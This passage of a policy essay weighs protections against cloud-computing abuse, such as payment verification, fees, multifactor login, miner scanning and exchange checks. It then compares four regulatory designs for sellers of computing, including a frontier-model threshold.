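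Payment verification has better evidence, though it comes from shopping rather than cloud computing. EU rules often require a cardholder to confirm an online payment, for example through a banking app. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply. Some of that difference may be because foreign payments are riskier anyway. Verification would have been less effective against Ho, who had taken over Merrill's card account and might have received the confirmation request himself.

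A nonrefundable fee of $1 per account would have priced out PurpleUrchin. Morin estimated that an account earned its operator about two cents a month, so the fee would have taken 50 months to earn back. The US Commerce Department estimated that an identity check cost $39, more than the $15 of computing that a free GitHub account could use in a month.

Heroku went further and ended its free plans in November 2022, after complaining about the effort it spent on fraud and abuse. This cut off PurpleUrchin, which had opened more than 100,000 accounts on those plans, but also honest students and hobbyists. PurpleUrchin's GitHub sign-ups peaked in the same month. Nobody has shown that the two events were connected, but miners can move from one free service to another.

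A second login step is probably the cheapest protection against password guessing, the method used in the Mykolaiv case. The 2023 Microsoft paper *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* estimated that this step reduced the risk of a break-in by more than 99 percent across the accounts studied. A second login step does little to stop someone from using a stolen API key, because software uses the key without anyone logging in.

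Providers can also look for the mining itself. Google Cloud sells a service that scans the memory of rented machines for mining software, and since 2023 it has offered to cover up to $1 million of some customers' costs if the service misses an attack. The offer suggests that Google trusts the service, but doesn't show how much mining the service catches. Scanning for miners also wouldn't catch buyers of stolen AI access, because they use the models for their intended purpose.

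Sharing information about abusive customers could have helped in the cases of Parks, Ho and Funnull, because each used at least two large providers. US law already lets financial firms share information about suspected laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 firms have registered to do so, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal 2025. Cloud companies would also need a way to correct mistakes, since a customer wrongly suspended by one provider might be refused by all the others.

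Exchanges are the most practical place to look for laundering after the coins have left the provider. Centralized exchanges received about 60 percent of laundered cryptocurrency, according to Chainalysis figures that Jiang cites. They already have to identify their customers, so better checks there would not require regulating a new kind of business. But by then somebody has already stolen the computing. Exchanges also learn little from the transaction history of Monero, the coin that TeamTNT mined, because its ledger hides who paid whom.

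### Four designs for a rule

A rule for sellers of computing would need a clear purpose, which even banking rules lack. When Ferwerda (2018) asked officials around the EU what anti-money-laundering policy was for, their answers ranged from reducing crime to complying with FATF's recommendations. Possible aims for a computing rule include preventing theft, exposing laundering and supervising AI.

Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) points out that banks face a conflict between profit and compliance, because launderers can be good customers. A cloud provider faces the same conflict with a customer who pays promptly in stolen coins, though not with Parks, who never paid. This suggests that providers most need legal pressure to act against launderers who pay their bills.

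Hijacked accounts fall in between, because the provider may be able to collect from the victim. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, so card companies have a strong reason to catch fraud. A similar limit for cloud customers would give providers the same reason, though it might make some customers more careless with their keys.

| Design | Abuse cases it would help with | AI oversight it would support | Main weakness |
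|---|---|---|---|
| Full MSB status for every seller | APT43; to some extent Parks and Funnull | Identifying customers, but not what they train | Covers a person renting out one graphics card |
| Risk-based rule for compute sellers | Parks, Ho, PurpleUrchin, Funnull, hijacked accounts and stolen AI access | Investigating misuse of rented machines and models | Hard to tell a good program from good paperwork |
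| Duties only for sellers that take cryptocurrency or issue transferable credit | APT43; anyone renting with stolen coins | Finding who is responsible for an AI agent that pays from a wallet | Misses fraud with cards and unpaid bills |
| Frontier-only threshold | None | Knowing who trains the largest models; enforcing chip controls | Customers can split work among providers |

Regulating providers fully as money services businesses would cost the most and would suit most of the cases poorly, because the rules for these businesses mainly cover payments, while the best evidence against thieves came from how they used the machines.

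A risk-based rule could require sellers to limit new accounts, verify customers before raising those limits, and investigate sudden changes in use. The 2024 US proposal includes a version of this by exempting providers with good anti-abuse programs. Banking regulation is moving in a similar direction. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed giving banks more freedom to focus on their largest risks and reserving enforcement for serious or systemic failures, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

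A compliance program can look adequate on paper but do little. TD Bank had such a program, yet it failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over about ten years and pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiracy charges related to money laundering. A regulator of cloud companies would do better to check how quickly they stopped known abuse than to count the policies they had written.

A duty to check customers that is tied to cryptocurrency or transferable credit would apply to the sellers with the least reason to check on their own, such as hash rental companies. A seller could avoid the duty by having a payment company convert the coins to dollars first, but a US payment company would usually have to check the customer itself. The duty would not reduce the larger losses from stolen computing, and a foreign seller could ignore it.

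A frontier-only threshold would help with AI oversight but little else. Parks, Ho and every renter on Akash in 2025 combined would have fallen below the amount of computation at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule aims instead to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting machines in other countries. For that purpose, it makes sense to ignore small customers and check carefully who owns the large ones.

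Governments could adopt both of the narrower designs, because the two designs cover different businesses. A company that rents out Bitcoin machines has no hardware that can train an AI model, and a customer who spends $190 million on a training run is unlikely to need a mining pool.
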